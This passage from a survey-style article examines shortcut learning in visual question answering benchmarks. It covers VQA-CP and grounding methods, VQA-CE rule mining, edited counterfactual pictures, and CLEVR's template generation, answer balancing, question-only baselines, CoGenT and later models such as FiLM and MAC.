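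An experiment by Clark and colleagues shows how a model can overcorrect by accident. They added a misleading clue to a three-way language task and trained a model with g fixed at 1. In some cases, the model learned to counteract the clue, assigning a probability of 22.5% to the answer the clue pointed to, when ignoring the clue would have given 33%. This fault would raise a model's score on VQA-CP. Learning g removed the fault in that experiment, which is some evidence that learned mixing does more than reverse the prior.

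Some of the gains may still be real despite this criticism. Clark and colleagues presented their method as a way to handle biases that a designer already knows about, and described choosing the penalty's strength on the test set as an important caveat. Teney and colleagues think that a moderate λ brings a small but real improvement on the "other" questions. They recommend keeping VQA-CP, but testing the same trained model on held-out questions as well as on the test set, and analyzing only the "other" questions.

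### Training models to look in the right place

Other methods are meant to make models use the relevant part of the picture. HINT (human importance-aware network tuning) uses maps of where people looked when they answered a question. It ranks regions by how strongly they affect the model's confidence in the correct answer, and trains the model until this ranking resembles the human one. SCR (self-critical reasoning) also penalises a model if an influential region supports a wrong answer more strongly than the right one. Both methods improved accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by eight to ten points.

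In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions. UpDown scored 40.1% without either method. HINT raised this to 48.2% with the human maps, 48.0% with the maps inverted to favour irrelevant regions, and 48.1% with random regions. SCR scored 49.1% to 49.2% in all three conditions. The differences between right and wrong regions were not statistically significant.

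Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to a weakening of the model's learned prior. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. To test this explanation, they used a much cruder method, adding a loss term for 1% of the training examples that treats every answer as wrong, including the correct one. The resulting model scored 48.9% without any information about where to look.

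The human maps had a small effect on which image regions influenced the models' answers. For each correct answer, Shrestha and colleagues checked whether the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones. It was for 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's, both higher than for the versions trained on wrong regions.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, defend visual grounding methods, which train a model to attend to the relevant parts of an image. These methods assume that the model's input contains the relevant objects, but object detectors often miss or mislabel them. If the detector misses a banana, the model cannot learn to attend to it. Reich and Schultz report that the methods can be much more effective when the relevant information is present. This is a good reason to keep working on them, but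 the earlier gains on VQA-CP still did not depend on attending to the right place.

### Shortcuts that combine words and objects

VQA-CP changes only the link between question types and answers. A model could also learn to answer "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket. A question-only model would miss this shortcut because it doesn't see the picture.

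In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched VQA v2 for such rules. They reduced each training example to the words in the question, the objects a detector found in the picture, and the answer. An algorithm then looked for combinations that occurred at least about eight times. They kept a combination as a rule if its answer was correct for at least 30% of the examples with the same words and objects, and discarded rules that only duplicated a better one.

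This left about 1.12 million rules, of which around 90% combine words with objects. About 50,000 use only words and 77,000 use only objects. The racket rule was right for 98% of the 667 training examples it applied to and 99% of 291 validation examples. It fails on the question "What sport field is in the background?" when the picture has both a racket and a soccer field.

The 90% is a share of rules, not of questions, and many of the rules are nearly identical, such as two about giraffes that differ only in the word "these". There are also far more ways to combine words with objects than to combine words alone. But that doesn't fully explain the 90%, because when several rules fit an example, the most reliable one used both words and objects 92% of the time. Overall, the rules do no better than the language prior, since a program that lets them vote scored 42.26% on the validation questions,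 slightly below a question-only model.

Dancette and colleagues then used the rules to divide the validation questions into 63,298 counterexamples, where every rule that applies gives a wrong answer, and 147,681 easy examples, where at least one rule gives the right answer. They left out the few questions that no rule covers. This test, called VQA-CE, can evaluate any model trained on VQA v2 without retraining.

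| Model | All | Counterexamples | Easy | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes of the rules | 42.26 | 0.00 | 61.13 | 22.64 |
| Question only | 44.12 | 11.59 | 58.61 | 15.95 |
| UpDown | 63.52 | 33.91 | 76.69 | 39.74 |
| ViLBERT (pretrained) | 67.77 | 39.24 | 80.50 | not tested |
| UpDown with RUBi | 61.88 | 32.25 | 75.03 | 44.23 |
| UpDown with learned mixing and penalty | 61.15 | 34.26 | 73.12 | 52.05 |
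| UpDown with random pictures | 63.34 | 34.41 | 76.21 | 55.37 |

The models that use pictures scored almost 30 points lower on the counterexamples than overall. This gap probably overstates how much they rely on shortcuts. Questions on which a million simple rules all fail are likely to be harder in other ways, with rarer answers and more disagreement among the people who answered them.

The results for methods that reduce bias are clearer, because these methods were tested on the same counterexamples as plain UpDown. The random-picture method gained more than 15 points on VQA-CP but only half a point on these counterexamples, which was still the largest gain of any method tested. RUBi made the model slightly worse. These methods had weakened one link between question types and answers, and the improvement didn't carry over to other shortcuts.

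Dancette and colleagues also looked for rules that always agreed with a model's answers. Under one such rule, the answer is "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the picture contains a skateboard. UpDown and ViLBERT both gave that answer to all 31 matching validation questions, including the four or so for which it was wrong, whereas the question-only model gave it to none of the 31.

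### Pictures that contradict a familiar fact

A test like VQA-CP is not practical for current vision-language models because nobody outside the companies that train them can re-split the training data. Researchers can instead assume that a model has learned some well-known fact and edit a picture to contradict it.

Vo and colleagues did this for seven subjects: animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. For the animals, OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known species, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. People discarded the poor pictures, leaving 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. The questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", don't suggest that anything is unusual or normal.

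Five models from early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) correctly answered every question about a set of unedited pictures. On the main test, where the pictures had been edited to make the usual answer wrong, their accuracy averaged 17.05% across the seven subjects and 2.12% on the animals. o4-mini had the highest average, at 20.25%. About 76% of all answers were the ones that would normally be right, such as four legs for a puma. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

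Counting is hard for these models, but that cannot explain the whole result. Vo and colleagues also asked yes/no questions about the edited pictures, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models averaged 25.11%, while random guessing would have scored 50%. A simple classifier that used only the output of vision encoders, the parts that process pictures, reached 95.26% on the leg-counting pictures. The encoders presumably came from open models, since the five tested are closed, but the result suggests that this kind of system can detect the extra leg and that the error arises after the picture is encoded.

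A model's expectation need not come from memory. Vo and colleagues invented grids in which the number of marks per cell follows a regular pattern, except in one cell, and asked models how many marks that cell contained. The models were right 22.44% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers were the number that would have fitted the pattern.

Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the picture made little difference. Letting o4-mini crop and zoom with its own code raised its score by only two points, because it used these tools on just 30% of the questions. Models trained to count did better, at 36.02%. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later in 2025, did about as badly as the original five.

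The models in *CounterCount* scored higher in 2026, averaging 49.5% on altered pictures. The difference between that score and Vo and colleagues' 17.05% does not measure progress, because the two tests used different pictures and different alterations. Vo and colleagues' average also includes optical illusions and grids as well as familiar objects.

Evidence also conflicts on whether solved examples help. Vo and colleagues found that solved examples, such as pumas with five legs, did not improve the models' counting, and some models' responses included doubts about whether the examples were valid. In Wang and colleagues' tests, solved examples made the largest Qwen3-VL model much more accurate on altered pictures. The two studies differed in their models, pictures and choice of examples, so it isn't clear which of these explains the conflicting results.

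## Why were synthetic scenes proposed, and how does CLEVR keep hints out of its questions?

People wrote the questions in VQA v2 and VQA-CP while looking at photographs, and those questions could only be paired with new pictures or re-sorted afterwards. In December 2016, Johnson and colleagues at Stanford University and Facebook proposed generating both the pictures and the questions by computer. Their dataset, CLEVR (Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning), contains 100,000 rendered pictures of simple solid shapes and 999,968 questions. One question asks for the size of the cylinder to the left of a brown metal object that is itself to the left of a big sphere.

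### The case for artificial scenes

CLEVR is pronounced "clever", after Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to answer arithmetic questions. Careful observation showed that Hans was reacting to cues from the people watching. Johnson and colleagues think VQA systems may "cheat" in a similar way, for instance, by answering "snow" to "What covers the ground?" without understanding the scene.

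The cues in a dataset are spread over hundreds of thousands of questions, and someone has to find them before removing them. Johnson et al. acknowledge that Zhang et al. and Geman et al. had reduced bias in yes/no questions, but argue that this is hard to do for more complex questions without a precise, machine-readable version of what each question means. To even out the answers to the question about the cylinder, a program needs information that the English sentence alone does not supply: which other questions have the same form, which answers are possible, and which answer is correct in each picture.

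The argument slightly understates what was possible with photographs. Goyal and colleagues partly balanced the open questions in VQA v2 without machine-readable versions of them. Machine-readable questions don't strictly require synthetic images either. Hudson and Manning later generated GQA's questions from structured descriptions of photographs, and used the programs behind the questions to even out the answers to both open and yes/no questions. But people have to describe a photograph, and they miss things, whereas a program that creates a scene has a complete description from the start.

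Writing every question by hand is another way to avoid cues. Johnson and colleagues mention Winograd schemas, which are grammatically ambiguous sentences that take common sense to resolve. These schemas are slow to write, and the first phase of the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge had only 60 questions.

Their other main argument is that a wrong answer about a photograph is hard to diagnose. The system may have failed to recognise an object, reasoned badly about objects it did recognise, or lacked some everyday knowledge. *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (2016) gives the example "How many cellphones are in the image?", which a system that cannot detect cellphones cannot answer, however well it reasons.

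In *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes*, Malinowski and Fritz (2014) used DAQUAR to test a system that turns a question into a logical query and runs it on a list of the objects in the photograph. On simple questions made from templates, it scored about 60% when people had labelled the objects and 11.25% when a recognition program had, so recognition was clearly the main obstacle. On 286 questions that people had written, it scored 12.47% with human labels and 9.69% with the program's. People scored about 60% on questions of this kind, so most of the system's trouble here must have come from interpreting the questions or reasoning about them. A single score on photographs would have hidden that the system's main weakness differed between the two kinds of question.

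### Earlier synthetic sets

Artificial scenes were already an old idea in 2016. SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd described in 1972, reasoned about a simulated scene to move particular objects in it. Johnson and colleagues cite it as early evidence that hand-programmed language understanding is brittle.

Two datasets are closer to CLEVR, but neither combines artificial scenes with generated questions. Malinowski and Fritz generated the 420 questions in DAQUAR's synthetic part from eight templates, such as "How many {color} {object} are in {image_id}?" The pictures are photographs of rooms, though, so recognition errors remain. The clip-art half of VQA v1 has artificial scenes and far more questions, but people wrote the questions while looking at the scenes, which led to visual priming. These questions also have no machine-readable form, and nobody balanced the answers when collecting them.

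SHAPES, from *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015), comes closest. *Learning to Reason* (2017), which tests a later model on SHAPES, describes its pictures as coloured shapes on a three-by-three grid. A typical question is "Is there a red shape above a circle?" Andreas and colleagues wanted questions that combine several properties, because most questions about photographs require only one or two pieces of information. Photographs also seldom contain the right distractors. A picture with a red house and a blue car would be a good test of "Is there a blue house?", because a system that only detects "blue" and "house" would wrongly answer yes.

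To prevent a model from guessing the most common answer, Andreas and colleagues made every SHAPES question a yes/no question. Always giving the majority answer still scored 63.0%, and a standard network that used both picture and question reached only 65.3%. Their modular network scored 90.6%. The dataset has 15,616 pairs of picture and question but only 244 different questions, or 64 pictures per question on average, so its language varies little. Because every answer is yes or no, it also cannot test whether a system can answer with a number or a colour.

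### Building a scene

The objects in CLEVR are cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each is large or small, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, and has one of eight colours, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 possible kinds of object. Johnson and colleagues generate each picture as follows:

1. A program picks between three and ten objects with random attributes and positions. The result is a scene graph, a structured list of the objects, their attributes and their spatial relations.
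2. The program makes sure that no two objects intersect and that every object is at least partly visible. It also keeps the centres of any two objects slightly apart in the picture, both horizontally and vertically, so that it is clear which one is further left.
3. Blender, a 3D graphics program, renders the scene. The lights and camera shift slightly at random from one picture to the next.

Spatial words need an exact definition if a program is to use them. Johnson and colleagues tried to generate questions that matched ordinary usage and found it difficult, because the meaning of "behind" depends on the viewpoint and context as well as the positions of the objects. They settled on a simple rule. If d is the direction in which the camera points, flattened onto the ground, and p(A) and p(B) are the positions of two objects on the ground, then

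A is behind B if (p(A) − p(B)) · d > 0

In other words, A is further along the camera's line of sight. "Left", "right" and "in front" have similar definitions. The rule always gives a clear answer, but it can sound unnatural, since an object can be "behind" another while standing far off to one side.

Johnson and colleagues describe the information in each picture as "complete and exclusive", meaning that the picture contains everything needed to answer the question and that outside knowledge cannot improve a guess. Someone who knows about fruit can guess that a banana is yellow, but no experience of the world makes a rubber cylinder more likely to be cyan than brown. Random attributes therefore remove the regularities that come from the world, and templates remove the habits of people who write questions while looking at a picture, which leaves the generating program as the remaining source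 of hints.

### Running a question as a program

Each CLEVR question has a functional program, a chain of simple operations that a computer can run on the scene graph. In the paper's supplement, Johnson and colleagues use the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" The scene has a small brown cube at the front, a gray cylinder behind it and a large brown cube at the back. The program has seven steps, each of which uses the result of the one before:

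| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `scene`: take every object | small cube, cylinder, large cube |
| 2 | `filter_shape`: keep the cylinders | cylinder |
| 3 | `unique`: check that exactly one object is left | cylinder |
| 4 | `relate`: find everything behind it | large cube |
| 5 | `filter_shape`: keep the cubes | large cube |
| 6 | `unique`: check that exactly one object is left | large cube |
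| 7 | `query_color`: read its colour | brown |

No person has to answer the question, so there are no conflicting answers to average and no need for partial credit. Other operations count a set of objects, check whether it is empty, combine two sets, compare two numbers or attributes, or find the objects that share an attribute with a given object. The last operation determines the question type. The question above asks for a colour, while "Are there any cubes to the right of the red thing?" asks whether something exists.

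The `unique` operation also detects ill-posed questions, in which a phrase such as "the cube" does not refer to exactly one object. "What color is the cube?" is ill-posed in this scene because there are two cubes. Even though both are brown, the program stops with an error at `unique`, and the generator discards the question.

A degenerate question has the opposite problem, since it contains a description that isn't needed to find the answer. "What color is the cylinder behind the small cube?" has a clear answer in this scene, gray. But there is only one cylinder, so a system could ignore "behind the small cube" and still find the right object. If the dataset were full of such questions, a model could score well on seemingly complex questions by finding one object and reporting its color.

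The original question shows a limit of the check for degenerate questions. A system needs the phrase "behind the cylinder" to know which cube the question is about, so the question is not degenerate. Yet a system that looked at the wrong cube would also answer "brown". The "effective question" is Johnson and colleagues' term for the shortest version of a program that still gives the right answer. Here it amounts to "What color is the cube?" They keep questions like this one in the dataset, so a correct answer does not prove that a model carried out every step.

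### Families of questions

The operations can form an unlimited number of programs, many of which would make no sense in English. Johnson and colleagues therefore used 90 question families. Each family has one program template and an average of four sentence templates that express it. The team wrote one or two sentences for each family by hand, then paid crowd workers to rephrase them.

A simple sentence template is "How many COLOR MATERIAL things are there?", where the capitals mark slots. If the colour is red and the material slot is empty, the question becomes "How many red things are there?", and the program leaves out the operation that filters by material.

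*CLEVR Question Generation*, the documentation for the code, gives a longer template for questions about the size of an object that has some relation to another. The template has nine slots and six wordings, including "What size is the..." and "There is a...; how big is it?" The program also swaps in synonyms at random, such as "ball" for "sphere", and leaves out optional words like "that is" half the time.

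Constraints on some slots prevent a question from containing its own answer. In the template that asks for an object's size, the slot for that object's size must stay empty. Otherwise the program could produce "What size is the big thing left of the sphere?" For questions that compare two numbers, another constraint requires the two descriptions to refer to different sets of objects. This excludes "Are there an equal number of spheres and balls?", whose answer is always "yes".

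Filling the slots at random would waste much time. One object description has 3 × 9 × 3 × 4 = 324 possible forms, counting the empty option in each slot. The nine-slot template allows 324 × 4 × 108 = 139,968 combinations, with 108 forms for the second description because it cannot mention size. The longest templates have 19 slots, enough for four descriptions and three relations, and allow about 700 billion combinations before any constraints. Nearly all of these are useless for a given picture.

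The generator instead uses a depth-first search. It fills the slots in the order the program uses them and runs the unfinished program on the scene graph as it goes. If the picture has no sphere, the search drops every question about something to the right of "the sphere" without trying the colours and shapes that might come next. When it reaches a dead end, it goes back to the last choice and tries another.

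Justin Johnson posted a version of the script on GitHub under the username jcjohnson. It may differ in detail from the one that produced the released questions, but it shows how the method works. For each scene, the script first lists which descriptions fit which objects. Each object fits only 16 descriptions, because each of its four attributes is either mentioned or not, so at most 160 of the 324 possible descriptions can fit an object in a ten-object scene. If a phrase has to identify one object, the script considers only the descriptions that fit exactly one.

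For questions about whether something exists, the script uses equal numbers of descriptions that fit an object in the picture and descriptions that fit nothing in it. If every description fit an object, the answer to "Is there a red cube?" would always be "yes", and the script would reproduce the visual priming bias.

### Evening out the answers

Even with these precautions, some answers would be more common than others. The generator corrects for this by rejection sampling, producing more questions than it needs and discarding some of those with common answers.

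Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that one family asks whether a certain object exists, and that its first 1,000 valid questions have the answer "no" 800 times and "yes" 200 times. A question-only model could score 80% by always answering "no". Now keep each question with probability

(number of questions with the rarest answer) / (number of questions with this answer)

The sampling keeps all 200 "yes" questions and each of the 800 "no" questions with probability 200/800, which leaves about 200 of each and discards about 600. Always answering "no" then scores about 50%.

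Johnson's script reaches a similar result with a running tally for each family. It rejects a question if its answer has already occurred more than 1.1 times as often as the second most common answer. If the tally is 45 "no" and 40 "yes", the limit is 44, so the script rejects another "no" and searches the same picture for a way to fill the slots that makes the answer "yes". If it finds none, it moves on to another family. It tries the families with the fewest questions first and aims for ten questions per picture. The full dataset is only 32 questions short of a million, so the script almost always found enough.

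Balancing answers within each question family is more practical than balancing them for each question. CLEVR has 853,554 different questions, so most occur only once and have only one answer to count. Johnson and colleagues balance by family because questions in a family share a linguistic structure, which a question-only model would be likely to exploit. But this evens out the distribution of answers for each family, P(A|family), rather than for each question, P(A|Q), so the distribution can still differ between questions in the same family.

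Counting questions are the hardest to balance. The answer can be anything from 0 to 10, but it can be 10 only if the picture has ten objects that all fit the description. Johnson and colleagues say the sampler pushes these answers towards an even distribution without enforcing one.

The script's rules can still leave answers uneven. The main rule only prevents the most common answer from getting far ahead of the second. Another rejects any answer that has occurred more than five times as often as the median answer, but it treats the median as at least 5, so an answer has to occur at least 26 times before the rule applies. By default, the script resets its tallies every 250 pictures. With ten questions per picture and 90 families, each family gets only about 28 questions between resets. A counting family could end up with ten answers of "0", ten of "1", six of "2" and two of "3" without breaking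 either rule. Always answering "0" would then score 36%, compared with 9% if all eleven answers were equally common.

Rejecting degenerate questions can also create a hint. For example, a picture might contain one small red metal cube, and the question might be "Is there a small red metal cube left of the sphere?" If the cube is on the left, the relation excludes nothing, so the script classes the question as degenerate. If the cube is on the right, the relation excludes it, and the answer is "no". A generator that rejected every degenerate question would use a description this detailed only when the answer was "no", unless two objects happened to fit it.

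The script does allow some trivial relations, up to a tenth of the options at that step, so "yes" remains possible. "Is there a cube left of the sphere?" is less affected, because some cubes may be on the left and others on the right. A family can therefore have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers even though the answer to its more detailed questions is more often "no". A question-only model could learn this pattern from the number of adjectives.

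Johnson and colleagues made their claim slightly more cautious between versions of the paper. They wrote in 2016 that they "minimize" question-conditional bias through rejection sampling, then changed "minimize" to "control" in the version published in 2017. In both versions, they wrote that sampling largely eliminates the biases.

### How well could a model guess if the balance were perfect?

Even if the answers are perfectly balanced, a model can guess some of them correctly. The table combines the share of each question type, as Johnson and colleagues report it, with the number of possible answers to that type. The last column shows the best score a model could get without seeing the picture if every possible answer to each question were equally likely.

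| What the question asks for | Share of questions | Possible answers | Best score without the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A count | 24% | 11 | 9.1% |
| Whether something exists | 13% | 2 | 50% |
| A comparison of two counts | 8% | 2 | 50% |
| A comparison of two objects' attributes | 16% | 2 | 50% |
| A colour | 9% | 8 | 12.5% |
| A shape | 9% | 3 | 33.3% |
| A size | 9% | 2 | 50% |
| A material | 9% | 2 | 50% |

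The shares add up to 97% because of rounding. The weighted average of the last column is about 35%, so a question-only score well above that would mean the wording still contains hints. About 37% of the questions have yes/no answers, close to the 38% in VQA v1, so CLEVR does not get its balance by leaving out open questions.

### Why CLEVR needs other datasets alongside it

Johnson and colleagues stress that a high score on CLEVR "is not an end goal in itself". A program written to recognise the 96 kinds of object and translate the 90 families of questions into their functional programs might do very well on CLEVR but be useless on a photograph of a kitchen. They therefore recommend using CLEVR alongside other VQA datasets. Andreas and colleagues had taken the same view of SHAPES, describing success on it as necessary but not sufficient for robust visual question answering.

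CLEVR excludes outside knowledge, which makes it easier to tell whether a model is reasoning from the picture, but it therefore cannot test whether the model has such knowledge or uses it sensibly. Its simple shapes reduce recognition errors, but a system that helps a blind person in a shop has to recognise thousands of kinds of object. Photographs test these abilities, but questions about them contain more hints, and it is harder to tell why a model fails.

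The two kinds of test are most informative when the same system takes both. If researchers build one model for CLEVR and a different one for photographs, two good scores do not show that either model can both recognise everyday objects and reason about them. The release from Johnson and colleagues makes it easy to build a model that specialises in CLEVR, because it includes a scene graph for every training picture and a functional program for every training question. A model can learn the individual reasoning steps from these, whereas VQA v1 has no such record for its human-written questions. The release also includes the code for rendering new pictures and generating new questions, so other researchers can change the rules and test whether a model's score depends on them.

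## Are CLEVR's questions free of hints, and do results on them carry over to photographs?

Johnson and colleagues checked CLEVR for hints by training a question-only LSTM on it, and the model scored 46.8%. If every possible answer to each question were equally likely, a model without the pictures could expect at most about 35%, so the wording must contain hints. A question-only model scored slightly higher on VQA v1, at 50.39%, but CLEVR's hints are of a different kind.

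### Where the question-only model beats chance

The table compares this model's scores with those from always giving the most common answer for each question type, from a standard network that also receives the picture (CNN+LSTM), from a network with attention to regions of the picture, and from people. All scores are percentages. The first column gives the best score possible without the picture if all answers were equally common.

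| What the question asks for | Even answers | Commonest answer | Question only | CNN+LSTM | With attention | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colour | 12.5 | 12 | 13 | 32 | 81 | 95 |
| A shape | 33.3 | 33 | 33 | 48 | 85 | 94 |
| A size | 50 | 50 | 50 | 59 | 87 | 97 |
| A material | 50 | 49 | 51 | 58 | 88 | 94 |
| Whether something exists | 50 | 50.2 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 96.6 |
| A count | 9.1 | 34.6 | 41.7 | 43.7 | 52.2 | 86.7 |
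| Whether two counts are equal | 50 | 51 | 63 | 57 | 60 | 79 |
| Whether one count is smaller | 50 | 52 | 73 | 72 | 82 | 87 |
| Whether one count is larger | 50 | 50 | 71 | 69 | 74 | 91 |
| All questions | about 35 | 41.8 | 46.8 | 52.3 | 68.5 | 92.6 |

The balancing worked on questions about a single object's colour, shape, size or material, and on questions that compare these attributes. On comparisons such as "Is the cube the same size as the sphere?", the question-only model scored about 50%. Together, these two types make up more than half of the dataset.

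Counting questions account for about eight of the twelve points between 35% and 46.8%. Most of those eight points don't require reading the question closely, since always giving the most common count scores 34.6% on them.

Seeing the picture raised the standard network's score on CLEVR by only 5.5 points, about as much as on VQA v1. On CLEVR's colour and shape questions, the question-only model scored at chance and the standard network scored not far above it. The small gap on those questions therefore came from a weak model rather than from hints in the wording, so the similar overall gaps don't show that CLEVR fixed nothing.

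### How a balanced family can still give answers away

"Yes" and "no" are equally common answers to existence questions, yet the question-only model got 61.1% of these questions right. Johnson and colleagues suggest that question length is the cause. A question about a "large red cube" may be more likely to have the answer "no" than one about a "red cube", because each extra adjective is another condition that an object has to meet.

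Suppose a scene has ten objects with random attributes. The chance that at least one is a cube is 98%. For a red cube it is 35%, for a large red cube 19%, and for a large red metal cube 10%. If a program chose descriptions at random, the answer for long ones would therefore usually be "no". Discarding surplus answers balances "yes" and "no" across the whole question family, but not necessarily within its short questions or its long ones.

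In this invented example, a family has 1,000 questions and equal numbers of the two answers:

| Description | Questions | "Yes" | "No" | Correct with the best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one adjective | 600 | 360 | 240 | 360 |
| Two or more adjectives | 400 | 140 | 260 | 260 |
| Whole family | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

A model that ignores the wording scores 50%. One that answers "yes" to short questions and "no" to long ones gets 360 short questions and 260 long ones right out of 1,000, or 62%, without using the meaning of the words. Balancing the answers at each length would remove this hint, but a model might still exploit another, such as the number of spatial relations in the question.

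Johnson and colleagues offer the explanation for existence questions only as a possibility, but their results for comparing counts make it more convincing. To answer "Are there fewer large red cubes than spheres?", a model can guess that the longer description fits fewer objects. The answer then depends on which description comes first, and one of the networks that received the picture lost this information because it averaged all the words of the question together. It scored 50%, 54% and 49% on the three kinds of comparison. The LSTM, which had no picture but read the words in order, scored 63%, 73% and 71%.

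These figures are the same in the preprint and the published paper, and both abstracts still describe the biases as "minimal". Hudson and Manning (2018) make a stronger claim in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, where they call CLEVR's questions "unbiased" and say they leave no shortcuts around the reasoning. But their results table lists the question-only model at 69.8% on comparisons of counts.

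Researchers still build datasets this way. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 9,000 template questions about coloured shapes to study what happens inside a vision-language model. A program recomputed every answer and found no errors, but correct answers can still be easy to guess from the question alone. Detecting that requires a question-only model.

### Using the picture but skipping the reasoning

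Testing a question-only model cannot reveal shortcuts that involve the picture. One CLEVR question asks for the shape of a large object to the left of a particular large blue cylinder, which is identified through two other objects. In the accompanying scene, every large object to the left of any cylinder is also a cylinder, so a model could look to the left of the wrong cylinder and still answer correctly.

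Johnson and colleagues measured how common this is by computing the effective question, the shortest program with the same answer. Their procedure works outwards from the innermost step of the program. At each step, it replaces everything done so far with the full set of objects in the scene and checks whether the answer changes. For the question about the cube behind the cylinder, it can drop everything except "cube", which is needed because both brown and grey objects would remain without it.

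Accuracy on attribute questions fell as the effective question grew longer, but the length of the full question had no clear effect. Answering a long CLEVR question correctly is therefore not evidence that a model can follow a long chain of reasoning.

A model can also use an object's absolute position as a shortcut. To find "a purple cube that is in front of the yellow metal sphere", it should locate the sphere and compare the two positions, but it can skip the sphere if the front half of the picture contains only one purple cube. Johnson and colleagues identified such questions by redefining the spatial operations, so that "in front of" returned everything in the front half of the picture regardless of the reference object. If the answer stayed the same, the question needed only absolute position.

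They then removed these questions and looked at the rest. The attention network did significantly worse on attribute questions. On counting questions no network beat the question-only model, and on existence questions none beat the most common answer. The networks had apparently learned where things tend to be in the picture instead of what "in front of" means.

The wording of attribute comparisons doesn't hint at the answer, so a score of 50% on them suggests guessing, though it doesn't show which part of the network is at fault. The attention network could name an object's size 87% of the time but could not tell whether two objects were the same size. Johnson and colleagues suggested that it was unable to attend to two objects at once, but a later result cast doubt on this explanation. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) replaced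 an attention network's simple linear classifier with a multi-layer one, and the network's scores on these comparisons rose from between 50% and 56% to about 71%.

### Cubes in unfamiliar colours

In ordinary CLEVR scenes, an object's shape doesn't predict its colour. Johnson and colleagues made a second dataset, CLEVR-CoGenT, in which shape limits the possible colours of cubes and cylinders. In Condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In Condition B, the two shapes swap colours. Spheres can be any colour in both conditions. Researchers train a model on Condition A and test it on both.

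The attention network named the colour of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time in Condition A and 51% in Condition B. On spheres, whose colours had not changed, its accuracy was about 84% in both. The network could therefore still recognise red, but it had learned that cubes are not red, and that association often outweighed the colour in the picture. Its accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders fell only from 90% to 81%.

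The restriction on colours also created a new language prior. In Condition A, the word "cube" in a question rules out half of the colours. The question-only model scored 20.2% on the colour of cubes and cylinders in that condition, compared with 13.0% on spheres. In Condition B, its score on cubes and cylinders was 7.4%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight colours. The effect resembles that of VQA-CP, though here the experimenters knew exactly which association they had introduced.

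Much stronger models had the same weakness. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) report in *FiLM* that their model scored 98.3% in Condition A and 75.6% in Condition B. Further training on 30,000 questions from Condition B raised the second score to 96.9% but lowered the first to 80.8%, because the model had largely replaced the associations it learned from Condition A with those from Condition B.

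FiLM turns each question into a list of settings for the part of the network that processes the image, and a small experiment suggests that some of its error came from these settings. Perez and colleagues built the settings for "How many cyan cubes are there?" by adding those for cyan spheres to those for brown cubes and subtracting those for brown spheres. All three combinations had appeared in training. The method could be applied to about a third of the questions in Condition B, and it raised accuracy on them from 71.5% to 80.7% without retraining.

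### From 68.5% to 98.9% in fifteen months

The best network in the original CLEVR paper, from December 2016, scored 68.5%. By May 2017, the model in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* had reached 96.9%, above the 92.6% that people scored. The model uses one network to translate the question into a functional program, then assembles a second network from small modules, one for each operation. The version that scored 96.9% was trained with the correct program for every training question. A version trained with only 18,000 programs, about 4% of CLEVR's distinct programs, still reached 95.4%.

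FiLM needed no programs and scored 97.7% in September 2017. Its visual network produces feature maps, grids that record how strongly some visual feature occurs in each part of the picture. A second network reads the question and calculates two numbers, γ and β, for each map F:

FiLM(F) = γF + β

A large γ amplifies a map, and a γ of zero switches it off. So a question about cyan objects can strengthen the maps that respond to cyan and suppress others.

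In March 2018, Hudson and Manning's MAC network (for memory, attention and composition) reached 98.9%, also without programs. It works through a question in 12 steps. At each step it selects some of the words, uses those words and its memory to select regions of the picture, and updates the memory with what it finds. For a question about a cylinder to the left of a green ball, it might find the ball first, then use the ball's location to find the cylinder.

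Hints in the wording cannot explain scores this high, since the question-only model got fewer than half of the questions right. The question-only score is still useful for judging weaker results. When Hudson and Manning trained on a tenth of the data, MAC reached 85.5%, while three earlier models scored between 49.0% and 54.9%. The earlier models' scores are worse than they look, because they are only a few points above the question-only score.

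Comparison with a question-only model also helps interpret results on long questions. Johnson and colleagues trained their program-based model only on questions with short programs. It scored 95.9% on short questions but 55.3% on long ones, for which its programs tended to be too short. On the long questions, a question-only model scored 48.6% and the attention network with the multi-layer classifier scored 64.3%. Building reasoning steps into a model therefore did not guarantee that it could chain more of them than it had in training.

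Models with near-perfect scores also made odd mistakes. Perez and colleagues describe a scene in which FiLM correctly counted one grey object and two cyan ones. It then contradicted those counts by answering "yes" when asked whether there were as many grey things as cyan things, and it also answered "yes" when asked whether there were fewer. This suggests that the model handled counting and comparing as separate tasks, though a few examples do not show how often it made such mistakes.

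### Questions that people wrote about the same scenes

To test whether these abilities depended on template wording, Johnson and colleagues collected CLEVR-Humans. Crowd workers wrote questions about CLEVR pictures that a smart robot would find hard, with answers that occur in CLEVR. Three other workers answered each question, and the team removed questions that most of the three got wrong. This left 17,817 questions for training, 7,202 for validation and 7,145 for testing.

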